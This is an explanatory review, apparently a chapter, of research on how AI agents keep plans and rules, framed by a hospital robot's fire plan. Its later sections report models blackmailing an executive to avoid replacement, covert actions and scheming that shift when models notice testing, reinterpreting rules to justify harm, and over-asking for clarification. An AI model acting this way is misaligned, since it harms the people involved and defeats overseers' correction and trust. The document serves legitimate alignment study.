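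To score an agent, they count the errands it did when they were due (true positives, $TP$), the actions it took that were not due (false positives, $FP$) and the due errands it left undone (false negatives, $FN$). They add these up over the week and calculate

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose three errands are due: sending a budget note, joining a rescheduled call and checking in with a manager. An agent that does only the first two scores $4/(4+0+1)$, or 80%. An agent that sends the note and also does something irrelevant scores $2/(2+1+2)$, or 40%. Both missed errands and irrelevant actions lower the score, so an agent can't score well by doing everything on every menu or by doing almost nothing.

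The researchers ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3 through the same week in several setups. In one, the agent kept a running to-do list. In others, it received periodic reminders to check the hidden channels, either on a fixed schedule or only if it switched them on. In another, a team of three helper models watched for events, hidden information and changed plans, and reported to a coordinator. The table gives averages over the eight models. The last two columns show how often agents did an errand on time when its trigger was hidden.

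| Setup | F1 | Actions not due, per week | Trigger on the clock | Trigger in another channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 25 | 46% | 3% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 17 | 45% | 2% |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 22 | 55% | 10% |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 61 | 60% | 16% |
| Helpers and coordinator | 45.2% | 34 | 60% | 5% |
| Majority vote of the helpers | 37.2% | 82 | 68% | 17% |

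The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as a GPT-5.4 agent's score, but the results tables show that this is the average for all eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, the highest score in the study.

The average also makes optional reminders look more useful than they were for most models. With reminders, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, went from 42.0% to 71.9%, a far bigger gain than any other model's. Leaving Qwen3-8B out cuts the average gain from about 5 points to 1.5 and puts the to-do list slightly ahead. Each model went through one fixed week only once per setup, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

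### Looking for the trigger

In the table, reminders every 30 minutes helped agents catch more of the hidden triggers but also more than doubled the number of actions that were not due. The to-do list cut those actions by about a third but did not help agents catch more hidden triggers. A hospital that tuned its robot to catch every alarm could expect it to abandon more lunch deliveries.

Agents did worst when they had to look for the trigger in a channel other than the clock. No setup completed more than 17% of these errands on time. One reason is that plain agents seldom looked, making only about 13 queries each in the whole week. But the helper teams made over 200 each and still completed only 5% on time. They had to check the right channel at the right time, recognise what the information meant and pass it on to the coordinator, and a mistake at any step was enough to make the errand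 fail.

The hospital can avoid much of this problem by connecting the alarm system to the robot, so that the model automatically receives a message when an alarm goes off and doesn't have to check. It could do the same for broken lifts and power cuts. This won't work for a patient who has collapsed round the corner, because somebody or something has to notice the patient first.

Errands lasting more than a day were also difficult. The best setup completed half of those the agent had heard about on an earlier day and slightly less than half of those affected by an update. In one run, GPT-5.4 did the errand that the current scene called for but missed one it had heard about earlier that was due at the same step.

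Triggers are harder to notice in PM-Bench than in the hospital, because a change in an appointment portal is much less conspicuous than a fire alarm. But about one errand falls due per step in PM-Bench, so the agent gets constant practice in checking for triggers, while the hospital robot would rarely need its plan. The hospital also couldn't tolerate the plain agents' rate of false alarms, roughly one for every three steps.

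### Keeping a plan and dropping it

An agent that fails to follow an instruction may still be able to repeat it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested this in conversations where the user states a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks for other things. They checked whether a later reply followed the rule. If it didn't, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to list its current rules.

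Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 875 replies, 79 of which were counted as failures. In 70 of those, the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the other models could also state the rule in 27 of their 32. These figures probably overstate the problem, because replies that followed the rule but answered the user's question badly also counted as failures.

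A second check avoided this by scoring only the rule. After 50 turns, six models could restate rules involving numbers every time, but followed them only 79% of the time. All the failures came when a model had to count something in its own reply. So even if a robot can recite the fire plan, the hospital should also set off an alarm and see what the robot does.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that stores each plan separately from the decision to act on it. For each plan, the system records the goal, any condition, whether the plan applies once or repeatedly, and the messages it came from. When something new happens, the model compares it with the plans it might affect and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. The system removes a one-off plan after the agent acts on it, and removes any plan the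 user withdraws.

On PM-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 76%. Missed errands fell from 46 to 20, and false alarms from 18 to 8. But Sonnet also received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day, which an agent in real use would rarely get. GPT-4o had no such feedback on this test and still improved from 48% to 70%. Its missed errands fell from 47 to 30, and its false alarms from 19 to 5. An earlier system that reminds the agent of relevant information at selected moments did nearly as well with GPT-4o, at 69%.

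A memory system that only retrieves related notes can make results worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut misses from 37 to 30 but raised false alarms from 46 to 60. In an example from Bei and colleagues, a user planned to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two such systems retrieved the plan when related events occurred earlier in the day, and suggested calling too soon. One suggested the call again after the user had cancelled it.

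Zhu and Yuan found a related danger in the common remedy of repeating the current rules to the model at every turn. Repetition helped when the rules stayed the same. They also tested 35 conversations in which the user changed or withdrew a rule. Models followed the old rule in one conversation without repetition, in 26 when the repeated list still contained the old rule, and in none when the researchers had updated the list. If the hospital moves its holding room, it has to update every copy of the plan that reaches the robot, or an outdated reminder may send the robot to the old room.

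### Long conversations and several rules at once

A robot may also have to handle a long series of requests while following a dozen standing instructions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversation length affects compliance. It simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using rules taken from real chats with AI models, such as "Don't use any pronouns". It tested 11 models: three Qwen3, three Gemma 3 and two GPT-oss models, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

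With one rule in force from the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% with rules added one at a time. The 63% drop is partly due to the design, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, fell by up to 12% with one rule, 25% with three from the start and 40% with rules added over time. Another AI model judged the replies, and a check found that it wrongly failed about 12% of those that followed the rule. The true scores are therefore probably somewhat higher, but this doesn't explain why they fell over time.

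When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to roughly its starting level and then declined again, often faster. A hospital could use this by restating the fire plan at the start of every shift, as long as the version it restates is current.

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in conversations of 4 to 10 turns. Models followed rules from the opening turn as often as rules they had just received. The conversations may have been too short to show an effect, but the two tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In the 50-turn conversations, the model's own replies stay in the conversation, so after breaking a rule once it may copy its mistake, much as the self-driving model in the first section kept braking because it had just braked. In the shorter test, a strong model had written the earlier replies in advance.

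However, models were much less likely to meet every rule when there were more of them. The shorter test covered 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On tasks with rules about format, which a program can check, they met every rule 33.4% of the time with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each extra rule cut the success rate by nearly 40%. Models were about as likely to follow any particular rule when there were more rules, but they had more chances to break one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 48.4% over all these tasks. Many of the rules were awkward, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text, but a strong model had completed each task in at least one of eight attempts.

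Letting a model reason before it answers helped considerably, raising one Qwen3.5 model's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, but it made the replies several times longer. A robot in a corridor full of people may not have time to reason for that long. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so current scores are probably better, but adding rules will still make a model more likely to break at least one.

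Emergency plans usually involve several steps in a fixed order, which also makes them harder to test. *SOPBench* (2025) measures how well agents follow standard operating procedures. It was created because earlier tests mostly checked whether an agent completed its task and overlooked how. A robot that reached the holding room by taking the lift would pass those earlier tests. For *SOP-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark, experts wrote procedures based on real industrial ones and added complications like those found at work. The hospital's test should record the robot's route as well as where it ended up.

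### What a deployed agent did with its prompt

Benchmarks use rules that researchers chose because they could score them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), released in September 2026, instead compared a working agent's behavior with the instructions in its own prompt. The agent, based on GPT-4o, had guided people through four days of reflection on their careers. The researchers classified all 17,930 conversation turns, mostly using AI models that they had first checked against two human coders.

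The conversations came from two studies with different prompts. The second prompt told the agent to keep replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies did. It also told the agent to ask "gently challenging" questions. The agent did so in 1.2% of turns, compared with 1.1% under the first prompt, which hadn't mentioned challenging anyone, so the instruction seems to have had no effect. The agent also offered praise or reassurance in 52% of turns, despite being told not to validate everything automatically.

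Both prompts also told the agent to respond with fixed wording if a participant mentioned self-harm or asked to stop early. This happened in only a handful of turns, and the agent gave the scripted response when it should have. That is encouraging for a fire plan, which also has a clear trigger and a definite response, but there were too few cases to show that the agent rarely misses a trigger.

Models sometimes break rules that can be counted and follow rules about manner. Under the first prompt, the agent was supposed to ask one question at a time, but about 40% of its turns asked for two or more answers. It was also supposed to collect at least 15 responses per session, but did so in only 7% of sessions. In tests by Xu and colleagues, models met 91% of individual requirements about things like tone, audience or persona, but only 38% of the rules about format.

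The difficulty of the particular rule probably matters more. Keeping to two sentences is easier than placing a word exactly, and playing a tour guide is easier for a model than disagreeing with someone it is inclined to praise. But countable rules have the clear advantage that people can tell when the agent breaks them. Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per reply, although they don't promise that models will follow the new version any better. A fire officer could replace "take care around patients" with a minimum distance and a maximum speed, then check the robot's logs for violations.

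### Rules that contradict expectations

Some contingency plans call for the opposite of what the robot's general knowledge would suggest. The usual advice in a fire is to keep the corridor clear, but California's regulator wants a robot to stop where it is if its own cart is on fire.

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this sort with a simple football shoot-out. They gave a model the rules and a commentary on ten shots, and asked it who won. In one version a team scores by missing the net, and in another the lowest score wins, but the counting is equally easy in every version.

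Two models that reason before answering got everything right. Among the other 12, the cheaper ones averaged 98.8% with the normal rules and 95.6% when misses scored. A group of more expensive models fell from 93.7% to 84.6%, and the worst of them, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81% to 48%. These are old models, and the results suggest that a single surprising rule in a short prompt is no longer much of an obstacle. The study also doesn't show that the wrong answers came from applying the real rules of football, since the models could have miscounted.

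Adding three worked examples made the models less accurate on average, even with the normal rules. Part of the drop comes from the questions, which the researchers took from the harder half of the original set. But the two reasoning models had made no mistakes on the original set, so harder questions can't explain why they fell from 100% to 91% when misses scored. The finding comes from one game, and the researchers are unsure of the cause, so it is too little reason for an officer to leave examples out of a fire plan.

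### Forbidding an action

The plan for the alarm includes a prohibition on using the lift. The tests so far gave the models little reason to break their rules. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested prohibitions in a situation where breaking them would help the agent achieve its goal or avoid being replaced.

In their best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and has a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. It learns from the messages that an executive is about to shut it down and replace it with another system, and that the executive is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to use this information, but the scenario leaves it few other ways to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

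The researchers then added explicit rules to the prompt, including one against using executives' personal affairs as leverage. This cut the rate of blackmail from 96% to 37%. Some models mentioned the rule in their written reasoning and broke it anyway, so forgetting the rule or missing that it applied does not explain every failure.

The scenario is contrived, and these models date from the first half of 2025. Developers have since changed results on this test through training, which the next section covers. But the prohibition described almost exactly the act the researchers were looking for, and the model received it shortly before choosing what to do. A fire officer can seldom write a rule that fits the situation so closely, and a robot that took the lift in 37% of fires would be too unreliable to use.

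## Training a model on written rules and the reasons for them

A plan in the robot's prompt works only if the model finds the right line when it needs it. As Pathmanathan and Huang point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), putting every rule a model might need in its prompt slows the model down, and it may still miss the relevant one. Developers can instead train a model on its rules, so that it follows them without having them in its prompt. They start by writing a *model spec*, a document that sets out how the model should behave. OpenAI publishes one under that name, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

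### How a spec enters training

One way to use a spec is *synthetic document training*. A language model writes thousands of articles, emails, blog posts and research papers that discuss the rules and describe an AI that follows them. The developer trains the new model to predict this text, just as it learned from web pages. For the hospital, the documents might include a memo from the fire officer, a trade magazine's account of a drill, and a nurse's post about a robot that waited in the linen store until the alarm stopped. Researchers call this stage *midtraining* when it comes between the initial training on web text and the training on conversations.

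Developers can also use the spec to generate example answers. They put the relevant rules in a model's prompt, ask it a question and keep the answer. Then they remove the rules and train the new model on the question and answer alone, so that it learns to respond as if it had read the rules. Anthropic has Claude write documents that help later models learn its constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, and responses that follow it. Claude also ranks possible responses.

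If a developer uses the spec only to produce or rank answers, the model has to work out the rules from examples, and many policies fit the same examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to avoid this problem. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and trains it to be helpful without any safety data. It then gives the model requests together with the rules for each kind of request, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. OpenAI filters the results, deletes the rules from the prompts, and fine-tunes the model on both the reasoning and the answers. Finally, it improves the reasoning through reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules.

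In OpenAI's example, a user wrote a request in a simple cipher and told o1 to answer without printing the decoded message. The model decoded the request and found a question about taking payments that the police could not trace. It recalled the policy on helping people break the law and refused. The rule was useful because o1 could apply it to a request in an unusual form.

### Does reasoning over rules carry over?

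OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a broader test with the research organisation Apollo Research. The researchers wrote a short spec against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. One clause requires the model to follow the rules even in unfamiliar situations. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on the spec and tested them in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

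On conversations that resembled real use, the same kind of training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two results differently, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. The models also became more likely to notice that they were being tested, and when the researchers edited remarks about this out of a model's reasoning, covert actions increased. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only when models can recognise that they are being tested.

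Smaller models may learn to reason about the rules without fully losing their old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning from stronger models. They then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a model's single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers also tended to be closer to what the model would have written before this training. Picking the answer least like the old model's cut successful attacks by about 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but somewhat reduced general ability. Because such a model can answer the same request safely once and unsafely the next time, one safe answer is weak evidence that it has learned the rules.

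### The same examples, two different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used cheese preferences to show how documents can change what a model learns from examples. They wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses, one because of a liking for affordable things and the other because of a liking for American things. For each spec, they trained a copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about that spec. They then trained both copies on identical conversations with statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie".

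The researchers next asked about subjects outside those conversations. The copy that had read about affordability consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but not trained on the cheese conversations generalised less well.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the hospital's recordings show the robot stopping for beds but not for staff on foot. They fit rule A, "give way to patients", and rule B, "give way to large objects". Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two after seeing the demonstrations $D$:

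$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both rules predict the recordings equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the recordings don't change the odds. Documents about why robots should give way to patients change the second fraction. During a fire, when many patients leave on foot, a robot that learned rule A stops for them, but one that learned rule B does not. Neural networks don't carry out this calculation exactly, but it helps explain several of the results below.

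### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on the agentic misalignment tests from the previous section, in which an email agent can do harm to avoid being replaced. In their spec, they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

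The models trained on documents about this spec and then on short conversations that complied with it. Each conversation had a single question and answer, while the tests were long tasks with tools in which the agent had to discover the opportunity to do harm. Harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. The rates were 48% and 14% with a version of deliberative alignment that used example answers with reasoning but no documents. That version used only the supervised stage of OpenAI's method, without the reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that documents beat the full method.

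The researchers then kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and varied the number of example answers from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding documents helped at every number of examples they tried. Without documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many if the examples had no reasoning, and 10 times as many if they included reasoning.

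With enough examples that included reasoning, though, Qwen3 reached almost zero harmful behaviour with or without the documents, so the test could no longer separate the two methods. Li and colleagues say that the benefit of documents might not last through heavy reasoning training. Needing fewer examples matters most to someone who has few, such as a hospital that can hold only three fire drills. It may matter less to an AI company that can generate 80,000 conversations.

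### Should the spec give rules or reasons?

The fire officer could write a long list of rules or a few rules with an explanation of each. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for spelling out the rules. When a model does something surprising, people can check a written rule to see whether the behaviour was intended, and argue for changing the rule. If the only rule is "be helpful and safe", the model has to decide everything else itself. Making the model more intelligent does not solve this, because people disagree about the trade-offs. A model also sees only the current interaction, and rarely has information about safeguards elsewhere.

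The last point applies directly to the hospital, since good judgement alone cannot supply local facts such as the choice of holding room.

Anthropic generally favours explained values over strict rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It also argues that training on a narrow rule can have broad side effects. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this is not in the person's interest, might learn that it is the kind of AI that cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and act that way in other situations.

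The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. They keep some absolute prohibitions for cases where mistakes would be severe. OpenAI includes its broader aims in the Model Spec to help settle unclear cases and does not expect explicit rules to ever cover everything that matters.

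The robot should have a rule to keep out of the lifts during an alarm, because a mistake could trap someone. If the officer also explains that the power may fail and that firefighters may need the lifts, the robot has grounds to stay out of a lift when the lights start flickering but no alarm has sounded, a case the rule alone doesn't cover.

Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added many detailed subrules, and the third explained the values behind each rule at about the same length as the subrules. The amount of training material was the same for each spec. Subrules and explanations both improved behaviour in the agent tests.

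The researchers also looked for reasoning in which a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify harm. The hospital's version might be a robot that decides the lift rule covers only real fires, guesses that this alarm is a test, and calls the lift. The rates were as follows:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

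Reasons did better than subrules on this measure, especially for the older model. All the results come from one family of tests, in which agents face replacement and so have a strong incentive to look for loopholes. The advantage could therefore be smaller for more ordinary rules.

### Reasons under pressure from later training

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) found that giving a model reasons for its rules helped little when later training rewarded it for breaking them. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules, using documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. One gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, a duty to favour America.

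The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. After 60 steps of this training, the models with constitutions gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in that form, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. The choice of constitution made little difference.

Learning a constitution had slowed the models down, but by then they argued in 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers.

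These results may conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they appear to. Li and colleagues' later training supported the spec, while the training here rewarded violations. A method can help a model extend its rules to new cases without protecting those rules against training that rewards breaking them. The reasons were also rather indirect. In the third constitution, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A reason about the people who might be hurt could have worked better, but the study did not include one.

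*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that documents did not control the effects of later training. It trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in a test as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from behaving badly in other ways if it later learned to cheat on tests, but they failed to prevent this.

If the engineers later retrain the hospital robot to deliver faster and reward it only for bringing lunches on time, it may become less likely to follow the fire plan, however well the officer has explained it.

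### Why OpenAI found little effect

Other researchers have trained models on documents about AIs behaving well that aren't tied to a particular spec. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The ordinary model made bad choices on 45% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 9% for a model trained on text of which about 1% described AIs making good choices in dangerous situations. Both models then had conversation training that included safety examples. When tested afterwards with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

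The questions were close to the training text. For each one, the researchers had generated an average of roughly 2,800 documents about an AI choosing well in a similar situation. Bad choices still fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions for which they had generated no documents, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. However, the second set, like the first, consisted of short scenarios with two options.

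In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much weaker results with documents from the same collection. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) about fictional AIs that made good choices. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about AIs that made bad choices, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason on maths, coding and similar tasks.

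On the multiple-choice questions, the copy that had read about good AIs did best and the copy that had read about bad AIs did worst, although the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The pattern mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. Both copies behaved at least as well as the third, and on one test the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved best. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

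One likely reason for the conflict is that Li and colleagues followed their documents with example answers that showed the desired behaviour, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor examples alone came close to the result of combining them. OpenAI's experiment is closer to their documents-only condition, which did not work well either.

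The documents also differed. Those in the cheese and email experiments explained a spec and the reasons for it, while OpenAI's described choices made by fictional AIs. But OpenAI's documents did explain why the AI had rejected the alternative, and fiction itself does not seem to be the problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used constitution documents together with stories to cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

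OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens might have been too few, but Li and colleagues used only 41 million. Another possible explanation is that the models differed. Even without the documents, OpenAI's model chose well on the multiple-choice questions much more often than the models Tice and colleagues used, so it had less room to improve. It also went through extensive reasoning training, the stage at which Li and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink.

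The tests do not fully explain the conflict, because OpenAI's included a version of the blackmail scenario. In that scenario, the copy trained on text about good AIs did best, the copy trained on text about bad AIs came second, and the copy trained on neither did worst. OpenAI tentatively suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour makes the topic more noticeable to a model. For a fire officer, this would mean that documents about robots handling fires badly might also help, though nobody has tested that.

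### Rules that no example demonstrates

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied several of these factors within one made-up task. A model had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage, either by maximising profit or by following a seven-clause charter. Some models first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed the charter, and others read about dispatchers who pursued profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter-following dispatchers, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about the profit-seeking ones. This repeats the cheese result with more complicated rules.

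The researchers then tested whether models would follow clauses that the examples left out. They trained models on documents about all seven clauses, but on examples that demonstrated only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them, while Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%. The documents included stories of dispatchers applying the two clauses, and the gains were smaller when general descriptions replaced the stories.

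This experiment is the closest in this section to the fire alarm problem. The two clauses are contingency plans that the model has read about but never seen in its fine-tuning examples. Reading about them helped, but a robot that followed the evacuation plan in 53% of fires would still fail to follow it in nearly half.

The results were worse in a second setting, where Baines and colleagues invented a version of the programming language Python with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. After training models on the documents, they fine-tuned them on examples that used four of the rules and tested them on four others. The models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as this fine-tuning went on. This may be because a model that sees hundreds of programs that don't follow a rule learns that programs don't need it. Similarly, 500 recordings without an alarm might weaken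 a fire plan that the robot had already learned from documents.

Fine-tuning examples that contradict the documents can also override them. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 ship examples (2%) with examples of choosing profit over the charter reduced the charter model's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%.

Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well and don't change the odds, so only the 164 conflicting examples gave evidence about the motive. Suppose the documents had made the charter a million times as likely as profit. Twenty conflicting examples would cancel that advantage even if each were only twice as probable under the profit motive, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. A few recordings of the operator taking a lift during an alarm, perhaps because nobody told them about the rule, could cancel the effect of the hospital's plan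 in the same way.

Asking the charter model about its rules would not reveal the problem. After training on the 164 examples, its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the clauses and endorsed them about as often as before.

The type of fine-tuning also mattered. Reading about the charter raised one model's rate of following it by 34 percentage points with supervised examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing before choosing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and still chose profit. These findings support the idea that OpenAI's reinforcement learning contributed to its weak results, but Baines and colleagues used a single artificial task and trained most versions only once.

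### When "if" becomes "always"

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described their attempts to train good traits into Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than most of those above. They trained it on documents about an AI with these traits, then on example conversations. The conversations improved behaviour on all their safety tests, which included long conversations under pressure and tasks with tools. The documents helped on most tests, and often added to the benefit of the conversations.

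The researchers found that documents taught the model to answer open questions, such as "What are three important values?", in the intended way much better than conversations did. But the first models trained on documents did not reliably show the intended traits in an actual conversation.

The researchers also taught one model a rule that was too broad. They wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples of it doing that. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

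They explain that if too many examples have the form "if X, then do Y", the model can fit them by learning "always do Y". Suppose the hospital trains its robot on 100 written scenarios, and an alarm sounds in 95 of them. A robot that always abandons its delivery acts correctly in 95% of these scenarios. In the hospital, the alarm sounds in 1 run in 1,000. The robot no longer misses an alarm, but it also abandons its delivery in every other run, so it acts correctly only 0.1% of the time.

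Google DeepMind's researchers reduced such problems by mixing in ordinary conversations and searching the whole dataset for overly common patterns. In the search, a language model read batches of examples and listed recurring habits, a program merged the lists, and another pass counted how often each habit appeared. The researchers also suspect that a document about traits works better if it explains when the model should not follow them, although they did not test this separately.

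Gaps in the training data can produce good scores for the wrong reason. The researchers' examples included no tool use, so training sometimes made the model worse at using tools, and on some tests this loss of skill could look like a refusal to do harm. Similarly, a robot that could no longer call a lift would pass a test of whether it avoids lifts during a fire.

The officer therefore needs to write examples in which the robot should carry on. Some can show silent corridors, but the most useful are probably those that resemble an alarm, such as a ringing telephone, a patient's monitor or the weekly test of the bells. The officer has to decide what the robot should do in each case, and the one-line plan to clear the corridor does not settle whether it should do so during the weekly test.

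## Training and testing in staged scenarios

A *staged scenario* is a situation that someone arranges to make a rare condition occur. For example, a hospital that has no recordings of a fire alarm for training its robot can set one off as a drill. During the drill, engineers can drive the robot themselves and record the right response for training, or leave it alone and see what it does.

Staging is much easier for agents that work with text. A developer can invent a company, fill its inbox with emails, and have a second AI model play the staff and make up the result of each action the agent takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs many tests of this kind. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that these tests have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, while tests of ability measure what it can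 do.

### Ten thousand correct answers

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in the agentic misalignment tests. They concluded that safety training had not taught the models how to behave as agents, because nearly all of it consisted of chat conversations without tools. In the tests, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned from web text, including science fiction, about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

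The obvious way to reduce an AI's misconduct in staged dilemmas is to train it on good responses to similar ones. The researchers had Claude write scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tested the model on three other dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed the right action in a situation much like the tests.

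Next, the researchers added instructions to the prompt Claude used to write the answers, telling it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within the rules. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new answers, the AI still resisted every temptation but discussed its reasons at more length. In one transcript, it noted that changing performance data would falsify records, and looked for a proper way to object to an unfair comparison with another system. Training on the best set of these answers cut misconduct to about 3%. Increasing the training text from about 29 million tokens to 85 million cut it to about 1%.

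One explanation is that many policies are consistent with the same correct action, just as many are consistent with the hospital's recordings. An AI that keeps working instead of blackmailing anyone might be following the rule "ignore gossip", "finish urgent tasks first" or "don't harm people to reach a goal". The reasons in the answer help show which rule it is.

### Training on advice

The researchers also tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks about a rule requiring human approval for any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, but the rule exists because an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude asks what went wrong in that incident, suggests acting instantly only where the effects are easy to reverse,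 and leaves the decision on any new limit to the people responsible for the grid.

In these conversations, the AI has no dilemma of its own and takes no action. Yet training on 3 million tokens of them reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

That broader assessment matters because a model can learn to pass one kind of test without improving much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on staged dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, if the hospital trains its robot on the same drill it uses as a test, the robot will score well, but the hospital will learn little about how it would handle other fires.

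The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude first wrote a scenario and a question, then revised the question. It then answered the question under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, and a fresh copy of Claude, given the relevant part of the constitution, rewrote the answer. Misconduct was 2% when the researchers skipped the revision of the question, within the margin of error of the full method's result, but 19% when they skipped the rewriting of the answer, barely better than with no extra training.

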